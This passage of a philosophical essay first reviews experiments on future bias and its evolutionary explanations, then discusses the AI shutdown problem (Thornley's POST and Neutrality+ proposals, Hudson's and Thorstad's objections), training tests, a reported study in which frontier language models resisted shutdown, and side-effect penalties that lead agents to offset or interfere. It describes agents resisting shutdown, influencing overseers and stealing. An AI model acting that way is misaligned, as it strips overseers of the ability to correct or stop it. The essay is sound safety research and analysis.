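A person who switches at two must count past pain as at least half as bad as future pain, but Greene's astronauts seemed to count it as less than a tenth as bad. Ruth Lee and her colleagues suspected that memory explained the difference, because the people in their stories could remember their past injections and Parfit's patient could not remember his operation.

Lee, Shardlow and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Past-future preferences for hedonic goods and the utility of experiential memories*. Participants imagined that they had just recovered from an invented illness, Denboravirus, and could not remember the past week. To stop them catching it again, doctors had either given them ten very painful treatments last week or would give them one next week, and a nurse had gone to find out which. In the first experiment, 82 per cent of adults hoped they had already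 had the ten treatments. In the second, the researchers told some participants that their memories would soon return.

| | Adults hoping for ten past treatments |
| --- | --- |
| The memories never return | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| The memories soon return | 18 of 36 (50%) |

The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant. Most of the people who chose the future treatment when their memories would return said that having one painful treatment was better than remembering ten.

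This does not show that they cared about the past pain itself, since someone who gave it no weight might still choose one future injection to avoid remembering ten past ones. The bias was strong when the amnesia was permanent, as in Parfit's case. But most real pains leave memories, so his case may make the bias seem more important in ordinary life than it is.

Shardlow and colleagues then compared how much people care about pain and about remembering it. They offered choices such as one hour of pain that people would remember or ten hours that they would not, with both in the past or both in the future. Memory mattered more, relative to the pain, when the pain was in the past. A future-biased person should answer this way, because she discounts the past pain but not the memories still to come. People also differed widely in their preferences, their reasons and how much pain they would trade.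 Those who are neutral about time, and those who give past pain almost no weight, can therefore be missed in an average.

If dreading a pain is usually worse than remembering it, people who want their pain to be in the past may simply want to suffer less in total. They would not be future-biased in the strict sense, and their preference would be easy to justify. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* tested this explanation and concluded that it accounts for at most some people's preferences some of the time. It is hard to apply to Denboravirus, because someone who hopes for ten forgotten treatments instead of one still to come would have to think that a week of dread is about as bad as nine treatments.

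The experiments with children are hard to reconcile with a simple evolutionary explanation. Lee and her colleagues found in 2020 that four- and five-year-olds preferred both their pains and their pleasures to be in the past, while children of seven and over had the same preferences as adults. This suggests that the preferences about pain and pleasure develop separately. It does not refute narrow adaptation, because an inherited tendency can take years to appear, as adult teeth do. In the first Denboravirus experiment, only 27 per cent of seven- and eight-year-olds hoped for the ten past treatments, even though they would never remember them. Perhaps the others were just comparing the number of treatments, ten against one.

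### Does it matter whether people think time passes?

The main rival to these explanations is that people are future-biased because they believe time really passes. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* reused the astronaut story, but made the astronaut a physicist who has discovered either that events really do approach the present and then recede into the past, or that they do not. Participants chose between a meal yesterday and a meal tomorrow, then said how likely they thought it was that our universe is like the one in the story.

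Of the people who imagined that time passes, 80 per cent (105 of 131) were future-biased, compared with 64 per cent (83 of 130) of those who imagined that it does not. But participants' actual beliefs about time made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that vividly imagining the passage of time may affect people's feelings, even if believing in it does not affect their preferences.

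The wording of the stories could have had this effect. In one version, tomorrow's meal is "growing ever closer to you", while in the other it will always be one day away from the reader's present location in time. A description of an approaching meal might make people feel more strongly about it without changing their view of physics. Participants may also have imagined the astronaut's beliefs so well that they set their own aside, in which case belief in passing time could still matter. The researchers had to exclude 433 of their 694 participants, and with only 261 left, they could have missed a small effect.

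Even so, belief that time passes can't be necessary for future bias if nearly two-thirds of people have the bias while imagining that time does not pass. The alien experiment also counts against this explanation. The earlier shocks are past whether or not anyone can affect them, so if the passage of time were the only reason people cared less about them, giving people a choice should have changed nothing.

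### Can an evolutionary origin discredit the bias?

In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Greene and Sullivan used the origin of future bias to argue against it. They proposed that people feel more strongly about their own future pains than their past ones, and that these feelings distort their judgement. When people have some emotional distance, such as when a friend on the other side of the world needs surgery, they seem to judge more soberly and prefer less pain overall. Greene and Sullivan concluded that emotion produces future bias, and that people would abandon the bias if they reflected on it.

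Greene's later experiments undermined part of this argument, since most people preferred Freddie to have had ten bad meals in the past. He and his co-authors accepted this, but suggested that neutralists could instead appeal to the difference between good and bad meals. If being past made an experience matter less, we might expect it to do so equally for pleasures and pains. A defender of future bias could again reply that people should make the bias even rather than give it up.

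Neutralists can also make an argument that does not depend on where people show the bias:

1. Evolution would have given people weaker feelings about past pain whether or not past pain merits less concern, because those feelings helped their ancestors survive.
2. People's confidence that Parfit's patient is right to hope for the ten past hours comes largely from these feelings.
3. So their confidence is not good evidence that past pain merits less concern.

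This is a serious problem for anyone whose main reason for accepting future bias is that it seems obviously right. But it doesn't show that the bias is irrational, since evolved attitudes can be reasonable. People presumably evolved to fear heights because falls killed some of their ancestors, and heights really are dangerous. If the argument works, it removes some evidence for future bias, but neutralists still need Dougherty's pill argument or something similar to show that the bias is a mistake.

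The argument may also discredit attitudes that neutralists think are correct, such as disliking pain and caring about tomorrow, since evolution produced those too. Neutralists need to explain why an evolutionary origin discredits only the *difference* in how people treat the past and the future. Their best answer is probably that we have separate evidence that pain is bad, from feeling it. Nothing about how a pain feels suggests that it will matter less once it is over. A defender of future bias could reply that the feeling doesn't show that it will matter just as much, either.

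Latham and his colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from their experiment. If people care more about past shocks when they can do something about them, their bias is at least partly a response to reasons, unlike a reflex or a taste for sweet things. But the result leaves open whether lack of control is a good reason to care less, or only a good reason to stop paying attention. Sixty per cent of people would refuse the final shock, but only 40 per cent of another group think refusing is better, so it looks as though some people's feelings are stronger than their reasons, much as Greene and Sullivan thought. This was not true of everyone, as 66 per cent of people who had no choice thought it was better to have had 10,100 shocks than 10,000 with one more to come.

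### Can it support the bias?

Fischer appeals to evolution for the opposite purpose, to support the future bias that his reply to Lucretius relies on. Someone who cares most about the pleasures and pains still to come will put her effort where it can do some good.

Timmerman objects to this defence because a survival advantage makes an attitude useful without making it fitting. The attitude may not even benefit the person who has it. People evolved to crave fat and sugar when food was scarce, and many now eat enough of both to shorten their lives, so the fact that a craving once helped people have children is a poor reason to indulge it today.

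It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from caring *less* about the past, since most of it seems to come from caring a lot about preventable future harms. Someone who also minded her past pains just as much would be more distracted and probably less happy, but she would still run from a bear. At best, then, the argument supports a habit of not dwelling on the past. Fischer needs more than this, because he wants to show that people have less reason to mind the years they missed before they were born.

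Evolution is more helpful in explaining why people dread harms they cannot prevent. Our ancestors can rarely have been certain that a danger was unavoidable. Giving up too early would sometimes have killed people who could have escaped, whereas staying afraid too long usually did little harm beyond lost sleep. Selection would then have favoured dread that continues even when a situation seems hopeless. If so, Parfit's prisoner can't stop dreading his torture just by realising that he cannot escape, and his dread would have the same cause whether or not the torture merits it.

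## Making an AI agent treat its shutdown as settled

Parfit's prisoner goes on dreading a torture that he cannot prevent. Some AI researchers want to build agents with roughly the opposite disposition. An *agent* here is a computer system that takes a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. A future agent might be able to stop people from switching it off, and these researchers would like it to act as if its shutdown were settled even then.

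Most goals give an agent some reason to stay switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent can reach this conclusion without fearing death, by predicting that the coffee will not arrive if it is switched off.

### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues described the difficulty in 2015. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, defines it as the problem of designing agents that meet three conditions:

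1. They shut down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. They make no attempt to stop anyone from pressing it, or to get someone to press it.
3. They are otherwise good at pursuing their goals.

Meeting all three at once is hard. An agent that never does anything would meet the first two, but it would be useless. If designers penalise an agent for refusing to shut down, it may disable the shutdown button before anyone can press it. Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that if they instead reward it for accepting shutdown, it may try to trigger shutdown requests.

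Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Its choice changes only how likely they are to press it. The main idea is as follows:

1. The agent prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on to what it expects if it shuts down.
2. It can make staying on more likely.
3. It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
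4. It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.
5. So it will interfere with the button to stay on.

By the same reasoning, an agent that would rather be off will try to get someone to press the button. The full proof also assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it plans by predicting its own later choices.

Designers might hope to make the fourth step false by training the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown. Thornley doubts they can do this reliably, partly because it is hard to specify what counts as interference. The definition would have to cover an agent that keeps its users happy by deceiving them, but not one that keeps them happy by doing good work.

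He also proves that the more an agent cares about later results, the more it will give up now to avoid being shut down later. A strongly near-biased agent would therefore be safer in this respect, but of little use for long projects.

### Having no preference about when to stop

A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in an agent's run, ending at shutdown. Suppose an agent's job is to make money. To be useful, it must prefer a long trajectory in which it makes $2 to an equally long one in which it makes $1. If it is indifferent between a short trajectory and the long one worth $1, it must prefer the long one worth $2 to the short one, which gives it a reason to avoid an early shutdown. At most one amount of money can make a long trajectory as good as the short one, and any other amount gives the agent a preference about when it stops.

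In his online essay *The Shutdown Problem*, which has the same main title as his article, Thornley notes that this argument assumes *complete* preferences. Given any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is indifferent between them, in which case any improvement to either would make the agent prefer it. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone who can't choose between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown may still be unable to choose if the accountancy firm offers another dollar.

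Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes deliberately giving agents incomplete preferences. Under the condition he calls POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but no preference between any two of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose it, and has no preference if it would sometimes choose each.

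Philosophers have devised money pumps for agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley thinks an agent could avoid them by choosing resolutely, and he cares less about whether resolute choice is rational than about whether designers can train agents to do it.

An agent that satisfies POST might seem likely to resist shutdown about half the time, since it chooses at random between long and short trajectories. Thornley answers that in the real world a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Even if it resists, it may be shut down early, and even if it complies, it may not be. Its options are therefore gambles over the same possible lengths, and he argues that it will not choose between these at random:

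1. The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.
2. An agent with no preference between some outcomes will not pay to make one of them more likely.
3. So it will not pay to make a long trajectory more likely than a short one, or the reverse.
4. Resisting shutdown nearly always costs something, such as time, energy or computing power.
5. So it will nearly always allow shutdown.

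For the second step, Thornley imagines an ice cream shop where a wheel spin decides your flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours on the wheel, you will not pay the server a dollar to make pistachio more likely. He calls the conclusion in the third step *Neutrality*.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an agent's work will be worth 2 if people shut it down early and 10 if they shut it down late. If it complies with their wishes, the two are equally likely. If it resists, the chance of early shutdown falls to 0.1, but the effort reduces the work's value by 1 in either case.

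| | Complies | Resists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value if shutdown is early | 2 | 1 |
| Value if shutdown is late | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of early shutdown | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary expected value | 6 | 8.2 |
| Expected value if both chances stay at one half | 6 | 5 |

An agent that maximises ordinary expected value will resist. Thornley's agent will comply, because resisting is worse by 1 whether shutdown is early or late. The result does not depend on the figure of one half, because for any fixed weight w on early shutdown, complying is worth 2w + 10(1 − w) and resisting is worth 1 less. The weight cancels, as the £80,000 already spent on the boat did. But the money spent on the boat really was settled, whereas this agent can affect when it shuts down. A causal decision theorist would take that into account and resist.

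The exact rule, which Thornley calls *Neutrality+*, uses a sum instead of an average. For each possible length, the agent works out the expected utility of an option if its run turns out to be that long. It then adds up these figures, ignoring how likely each length is. In symbols, it chooses X over Y when

Σᵢ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σᵢ uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where Xᵢ is what option X yields if the run has length i, and both options give some chance to the same finite set of lengths. In the example, complying scores 2 + 10 = 12 and resisting scores 1 + 9 = 10. With two lengths, this gives the same ranking as weights of one half. Designers can produce other weights by changing the scale of the utilities. If they want the agent to act as if early shutdown were half as likely as late shutdown, they can train it to treat an extra dollar in a short run like an extra 50 cents in a long one.

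Neutrality alone would settle this example, because complying is better at both lengths. The agent needs the sum when an option is better at one length and worse at another. For example, an agent might have to choose between earning $1 for its user now and investing the time to earn $3 later if it is still running. Taking the money scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. Such an agent could therefore still do useful long-term work.

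Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing she does will affect her chance of dying at any moment. She would still save money and start long projects, but she would not try to stay alive. The agent can behave this way without sharing her false belief. It may correctly believe that resisting shutdown would work, but give no weight to the extra running time it would gain. This makes it different from Dummett's fatalist, who stays out of the air-raid shelter because he wrongly thinks that sheltering can make no difference.

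### Tests on simple agents

Thornley and several colleagues first tried to train such agents in a single *gridworld*, a board on which an agent moves from square to square collecting coins. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, then tested whether the training carries over to new boards. On each board, the agent shuts down after a set number of moves unless it first steps on a button that delays shutdown.

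During training, an agent plays the same board 32 times without remembering its earlier attempts. The reward for a coin depends on its value c, on the most valuable haul m that is possible in a run of that length, and on how often the agent has already chosen that length:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the attempt, a counts the earlier attempts of the same length, and k is the number of available lengths. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent's first four attempts were all long. A long fifth attempt multiplies its reward by 0.9² = 0.81, while a short one multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23. Since the agent cannot remember its earlier attempts, it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can in that time.

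The researchers trained agents with two standard learning methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on boards they had not seen. They also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions about similar boards. "Neutrality" measures how randomly an agent chooses between lengths, from 0 if it always chooses the same length to 1 if it chooses evenly. "Usefulness" is the fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

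| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.769 | 0.742 |
| Language model, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Language model, new reward | 0.966 | 1.000 |

The agents with the new reward also collected more on unfamiliar boards, which surprised the researchers. They suspect choosing at random kept these agents from learning the training boards too closely. The neutrality scores are less impressive than they look, since an agent that chose the same length 79 per cent of the time would score about 0.75. The language model came much closer to an even split, choosing the best long option 436 times in 1,000 and the best short one 564 times. But its test questions differed from its training questions only in the coin values and the order of the answers.

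Cullen and colleagues also gave language models 100 questions in which they could avoid shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Influencing the overseer had a higher expected reward, but leaving the overseer alone gave more reward for a run of any given length. Models with the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for models with the new reward.

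This is an improvement, but models that followed Neutrality+ would have reduced the figure to zero. Because 47 per cent is close to chance, the models may have chosen at random between staying on and shutting down, as their training had taught them to. Thornley expects competent agents to avoid choosing this way. The group has not yet tested directly whether agents that learn POST go on to follow Neutrality+, but plans to.

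### Theft and traffic

Someone certain she could not affect when she died might drive without a seat belt. Neutral agents can be reckless in a similar way. Thornley imagines one that can earn $1 for its user by honest work or steal $2. If it works, it has a 99 per cent chance of staying on and making another $100. If it steals, it has a 99 per cent chance of being shut down before it can make the $100. On average, working brings the user $100 and stealing brings $3. But stealing is better by $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent steals.

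Thornley replies that the thieving agent will not resist shutdown, so people can shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is an advantage over a thieving agent that cannot be stopped, but it depends on people noticing the theft and being able to put the first offence right. An agent that gives no weight to the threat of shutdown also loses an ordinary incentive to behave well.

An agent that treats its shutdown as settled can still have reason to avoid accidents if designers define shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal. A robot wrecked by a car has then not been shut down in the relevant sense. In Thornley's example, a rubbish-collecting robot expects the signal at the fifth step whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an equal chance of doing 4 units of work or none, for an average of 2. If it waits for the traffic to clear, it will do 3 units. The time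 until shutdown is the same either way, so the robot compares 2 with 3 and waits.

### Lost performance

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he will either go to jail or not, and in both cases he will be better off if he has kept his money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise compares its options separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown, and ignores that some actions would let it run longer.

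Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. You should pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely and you would rather lose $10 than the windscreen. He argues that his agent doesn't make the mistake you would make by refusing, since it has no preference for a longer run to match your preference for an intact windscreen. This defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad's complaint is about its usefulness, because the people who built it may care a great deal whether it goes on working.

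The coin boards illustrate the loss. Suppose a model can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. A model with the ordinary reward always gets 4, while a perfectly neutral one gets 3 on average. Both score perfectly for usefulness, because each run is compared only with others of the same length. If the second coin were worth 400, the averages would be 400 and 201, and both scores would still be perfect. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary sense of usefulness.

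In practice the loss may be smaller than this suggests. Thornley expects an agent in the real world to rank gambles by Neutrality+ rather than pick trajectory lengths at random. Because only a shutdown signal ends a trajectory, the agent could also spend resources to recharge its battery or repair a broken wheel. But it would never spend resources to delay the signal itself, however valuable its unfinished work. Designers who worry about agents resisting shutdown may accept that limitation, but Thorstad thinks they should first establish how serious the danger is.

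### Small chances and good news

Hudson also objects that Thornley's agents treat tiny chances of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Suppose an agent receives a command that has one chance in 10,000 of failing. It can spend its last minute saving the user's files, worth 5 whatever happens, or starting a project worth 100 if the command fails and nothing otherwise. The project's ordinary expected value is only 0.01. But under Neutrality+ with equal weights, saving the files scores 5 + 5 = 10 and the project scores 0 + 100 = 100, so the agent starts the project.

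The agent has not resisted the command, but it has wasted its last minute. Designers could avoid this by giving long runs very little weight. But then the agent would also neglect long-term work before any command arrived, since its weights do not change when the command arrives.

Hudson's own proposal starts by letting an agent refuse shutdown without losing anything, so it has no reason to give anything up to prevent a request. The agent then receives a new goal, under which it scores each action as if it were going to refuse and gets a small bonus for accepting. Suppose that, if the agent refuses all requests, walking straight to a target scores 10 and detouring to disable the shutdown button scores 9. With a bonus of 0.5, walking straight there and accepting any request scores 10.5, the highest available score. Hudson also makes the agent care only about the score for its current action,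 so it has no reason to protect its goal for later.

The proposal removes the incentive to resist shutdown, and in Hudson's gridworld experiments it worked where standard training had failed. But it may not avoid the problem with the files, because an agent that scores its actions as if it will refuse to shut down will also prefer the project worth 100.

A further problem for Thornley is that learning it will run for a long time can be good or bad news for an agent, even if the agent gives no weight to the probability of a long run. He adapts an example from Soares and colleagues in which an agent will soon see the result of a coin toss and will make $2 either way. If the coin lands badly, the agent will keep running but earn nothing more. If it lands well, people will probably shut the agent down early, but the agent will earn another $3 if they do not. Before the toss, the agent can build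 a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands well.

| | No robot | Free robot | Robot costing $1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected earnings if shutdown is early | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected earnings if shutdown is late | 2.50 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| Score under Neutrality+ | 4.50 | 5.33 | 3.33 |

With the robot, the coin landed well in more of the long runs. A long run is therefore better news, so the agent builds the robot if doing so is free. Thornley replies that such arrangements will usually have a cost, and that even $1 is enough to deter the agent in this example. Once the coin has landed, the agent will not itself resist shutdown if resisting costs anything. Designers would still have to ensure that preparing in advance to resist always cost enough to deter the agent.

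### Does being asked make a difference?

All these proposals assume that a capable agent will otherwise tend to resist shutdown. Thorstad questions this with the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but he drops it when told to. His preference for eating it is *unconditional*, while his preference for dropping it is *conditional* on being told to. Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem describes only an agent's unconditional preferences.

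A shutdown request can change an agent's mind in two ways. It is evidence, because people who urgently want to switch an agent off may know that it is about to cause harm. It also changes the agent's options, because staying on now means disobeying someone, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care about that. Such an agent would no longer be indifferent to whether it interferes with the button, so the fourth step of the argument would fail.

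Thorstad is concerned with shutdown in cases where an agent would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He accepts that agents will not always do what people want. But he thinks it is a much stronger claim that an agent would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically told it to stop. He illustrates the difference with his dog, who is sometimes disobedient, but "he will not eat me".

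This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a prediction about all AI agents. It is less effective against Thornley's proposal, which he intends as a backup in case other training fails. An agent that cared only about making paperclips would learn from a shutdown request that people wanted it off, but it might respond only by acting faster. The two philosophers' underlying disagreement is about how likely training is to produce such an agent, which can't be settled by the theorem or the example of the dog.

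Thorstad's ideal is an obedient agent that knows it could prevent its shutdown and cares about when it happens, but accepts it because somebody has asked. Thornley's ideal agent would accept an early shutdown even if it cared nothing about the people asking.

### Would a trained system fear death?

Evolution may have given people a dread of death that persists even when they know they cannot escape, as the narrow adaptation hypothesis would suggest. The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that AI systems will acquire a survival instinct in the same way. He and Simon Friederich have compared AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people choose the traits they want, including docility. A system that refused to shut down would usually be a worse product, so its developers would have a reason to replace it.

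Training could still produce something like a survival instinct in another way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that an agent can go badly wrong if its reward even slightly mixes up what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. Staying on is a means to almost any goal. If designers rewarded a delivery robot for every hour it kept running, because running robots deliver more parcels, it might learn to value running even when there were no parcels left to deliver.

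A language model might also imitate the fear of death in human writing, even without natural selection or rewards for staying on. POST training could help, since it aims to remove any preference between longer and shorter runs, wherever the preference came from. But Thornley makes an exception for an agent that values *acts* of resistance for their own sake. Resisting is not a drawback for such an agent, so the last steps of his argument do not apply.

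Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive experiment so far, reported in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave thirteen of the leading language models of the time a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

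These models had a task to finish, and nobody had told them that shutting down mattered more. Clearer instructions made a large difference, as Thorstad reports:

| Instruction | Resistance |
| --- | --- |
| Comply with shutdown requests | GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the task | Grok 4 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | Grok 4 2% |

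Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then found that resistance in three leading models disappeared when the instructions explained how to carry out the shutdown. It also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped because a more capable system was replacing them. Fear of death does not easily explain this, since that explanation would hardly reassure a person afraid of dying. The models seem to have been trying to finish their task until it was clear what people wanted.

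Even so, it is worrying that one model still resisted shutdown 72 per cent of the time after a plain request to comply. Thorstad points out that this was one study of one harmless task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. Such limited evidence doesn't show that AI systems in general resist shutdown, or that a system with more at stake than a few maths problems would stop as readily.

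### Do language models care less about the past?

Researchers have tested language models for near bias by checking whether they prefer smaller rewards soon to larger ones later. There seems to be no published study of whether the models care less about past harms than future ones, or less about settled harms than preventable ones.

A language model's answer to Parfit's hospital case would be hard to interpret. Its training data probably includes Parfit and many discussions of him, so it could repeat what people usually say about the patient without having any similar attitude to its own past. Changing the details, as the experimenters did with disliked meals and alien captors, would make such repetition less likely but would not rule it out.

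Watching what an agent does would not help much either. Many agents aim to maximise the total reward from a whole run. The reward they have already received adds the same amount to every option, so an agent that counted it in full would behave exactly like one that ignored it. To tell the two apart, researchers would need something like Tarsney's case, in which a choice now affects, or is at least evidence about, how much reward the agent has already received.

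## Reversible and irreversible effects in the design of AI agents

Thornley wants agents to act as if their shutdown were already settled, even when it is not. But for an agent's other effects, designers usually want the agent to take more care when it is about to do something that cannot be undone. For example, once an agent deletes the only copy of a file, the file's owner can no longer decide whether to keep it.

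### Paying to wait

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping a decision open. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considered land that people could develop but never restore, when nobody yet knew how much they would come to value it as wilderness. Claude Henry independently studied the same problem that year. Leaving the land alone has extra value if people will learn more in the meantime, even for someone who is neutral about risk. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, which the OECD explains as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

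Suppose an irreversible act is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or −60. Acting now is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × (−60) = 20 on average, which is better than never acting. Now suppose that waiting reveals the true value but lowers the payoff by 5. Someone who waits will act only if the value is 100, so waiting is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 5 = 45 on average.

Waiting without learning anything would be worth only 20 − 5 = 15, so the information adds 30. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this value of learning for someone who waits from the net gain from waiting, which here is 45 − 20 = 25. If the two possible values were 100 and 10, the information would be worth nothing, because the person would act whatever she learned.

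She would need less caution with an act she could undo. If she could reverse everything at a total loss of c when things went badly, acting now would be worth 50 − c/2, which is more than 45 as long as c is less than 10.

None of this requires anyone to care less about a harm once it is settled. The loss of 60 is equally bad before and after it is settled, so a temporal neutralist should wait too. The moment before an outcome is settled matters because it is the last time that information can affect it. Waiting can also settle an outcome, as when a patient gets worse while the doctor waits for a test result.

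### Penalties for side effects

Designers often train an agent by rewarding it for completing a task, and it is hard to list everything they don't want it to damage along the way. An agent that earns its reward by carrying a box across a room may break a vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a general penalty for such *side effects*. At each step t, the agent receives

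r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state the designers compare the actual one with. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how much weight that difference gets. The penalty should be large enough to make the agent walk round the vase, but small enough to let it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

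One simple choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But once the agent has done anything irreversible, this penalty is at its maximum, so it is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. Krakovna's group proposed *relative reachability* instead, which measures how much harder each possible state is to reach than it would have been from the baseline, then averages the results. Breaking more vases puts more states out of reach, so the penalty grows.

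The designers also have to choose the baseline, and there are three common choices:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

This choice determines which changes continue to count against the agent and which it can treat as settled.

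### The vase on the conveyor belt

In one of the group's test environments, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the run lasts 20 steps. The agent should rescue the vase and then leave it alone.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent rescues the vase from the conveyor belt, because the vase was intact at the start and a broken one would be further from the baseline. The same baseline causes a problem when the belt is carrying a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the sushi after the customer has eaten it, so the agent takes it off the belt, even though this doesn't help it reach its target square. Krakovna and her colleagues call this *interference*.

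With the inaction baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a side effect of the rescue. Suppose the penalty is 2 for each step on which the vase is intact when it would otherwise be broken, and 15 such steps are left. If the agent leaves the vase where it is, the total penalty is 30. If the agent puts it back and it breaks after three of those steps, the total is 6. So the agent collects its reward for the rescue, then puts the vase back and lets it break. This behavior is called *offsetting*.

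The stepwise baseline avoids both problems. The agent compares rescuing the vase with doing nothing at that step, and incurs any penalty only once. At the next step, the vase will be safe even if the agent does nothing, so there is no further penalty to avoid.

| Baseline | Vase about to break | Sushi on its way to a customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Rescues it and leaves it | Takes it off the belt |
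| Inaction | Rescues it, then puts it back | Leaves it alone |
| Stepwise inaction | Rescues it and leaves it | Leaves it alone |

The results also depended on how the researchers measured distance from the baseline. For example, some penalties that ignored reversible changes did not lead to offsetting, because the agent could easily put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off incurred no penalty.

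### Harm that is on its way

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent did anything at that step, so the agent receives no penalty. The usual remedy is to predict two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting after it drops the vase and the other starting as if it had not. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives the penalty when it drops the vase.

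*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that this remedy does not solve. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house and break it. Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 10 and the time lost by closing the door is worth 1.

| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
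| --- | --- | --- |
| Stepwise inaction, with predictions | −10 | −11 |
| Inaction | −10 | −1 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty of 10 when it opens the door, because the predicted future then contains a broken vase. Closing the door does not remove the penalty, so the agent leaves the door open to save time. It therefore treats the harm as settled while the vase is still intact and could be saved.

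Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, gives a more alarming version. (Vika is Krakovna's online name.) An agent driving a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, but if it then does nothing, the car will go through a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent receives the penalty for the collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the agent might even receive a further penalty for braking.

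Closing the door and braking both offset an earlier action, so designers cannot simply rule out offsetting. Krakovna's test is whether the earlier action's effect is part of the task's purpose. The agent should not undo its rescue of the vase on the belt, because the owner wants the vase to survive, but it should close the front door, because nobody wanted the door open for its own sake. She recommends going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

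Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, objected that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that a reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting might also make the agent ignore other damage. An agent that earns reward as long as the vase is safe also has a new reason to avoid shutdown. They concluded that offsetting was unsolved.

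Doing nothing is not always safe, because a car on a motorway will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna's group noticed an odd consequence for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. On a winding road, the baseline is always a crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too.

### Keeping other goals within reach

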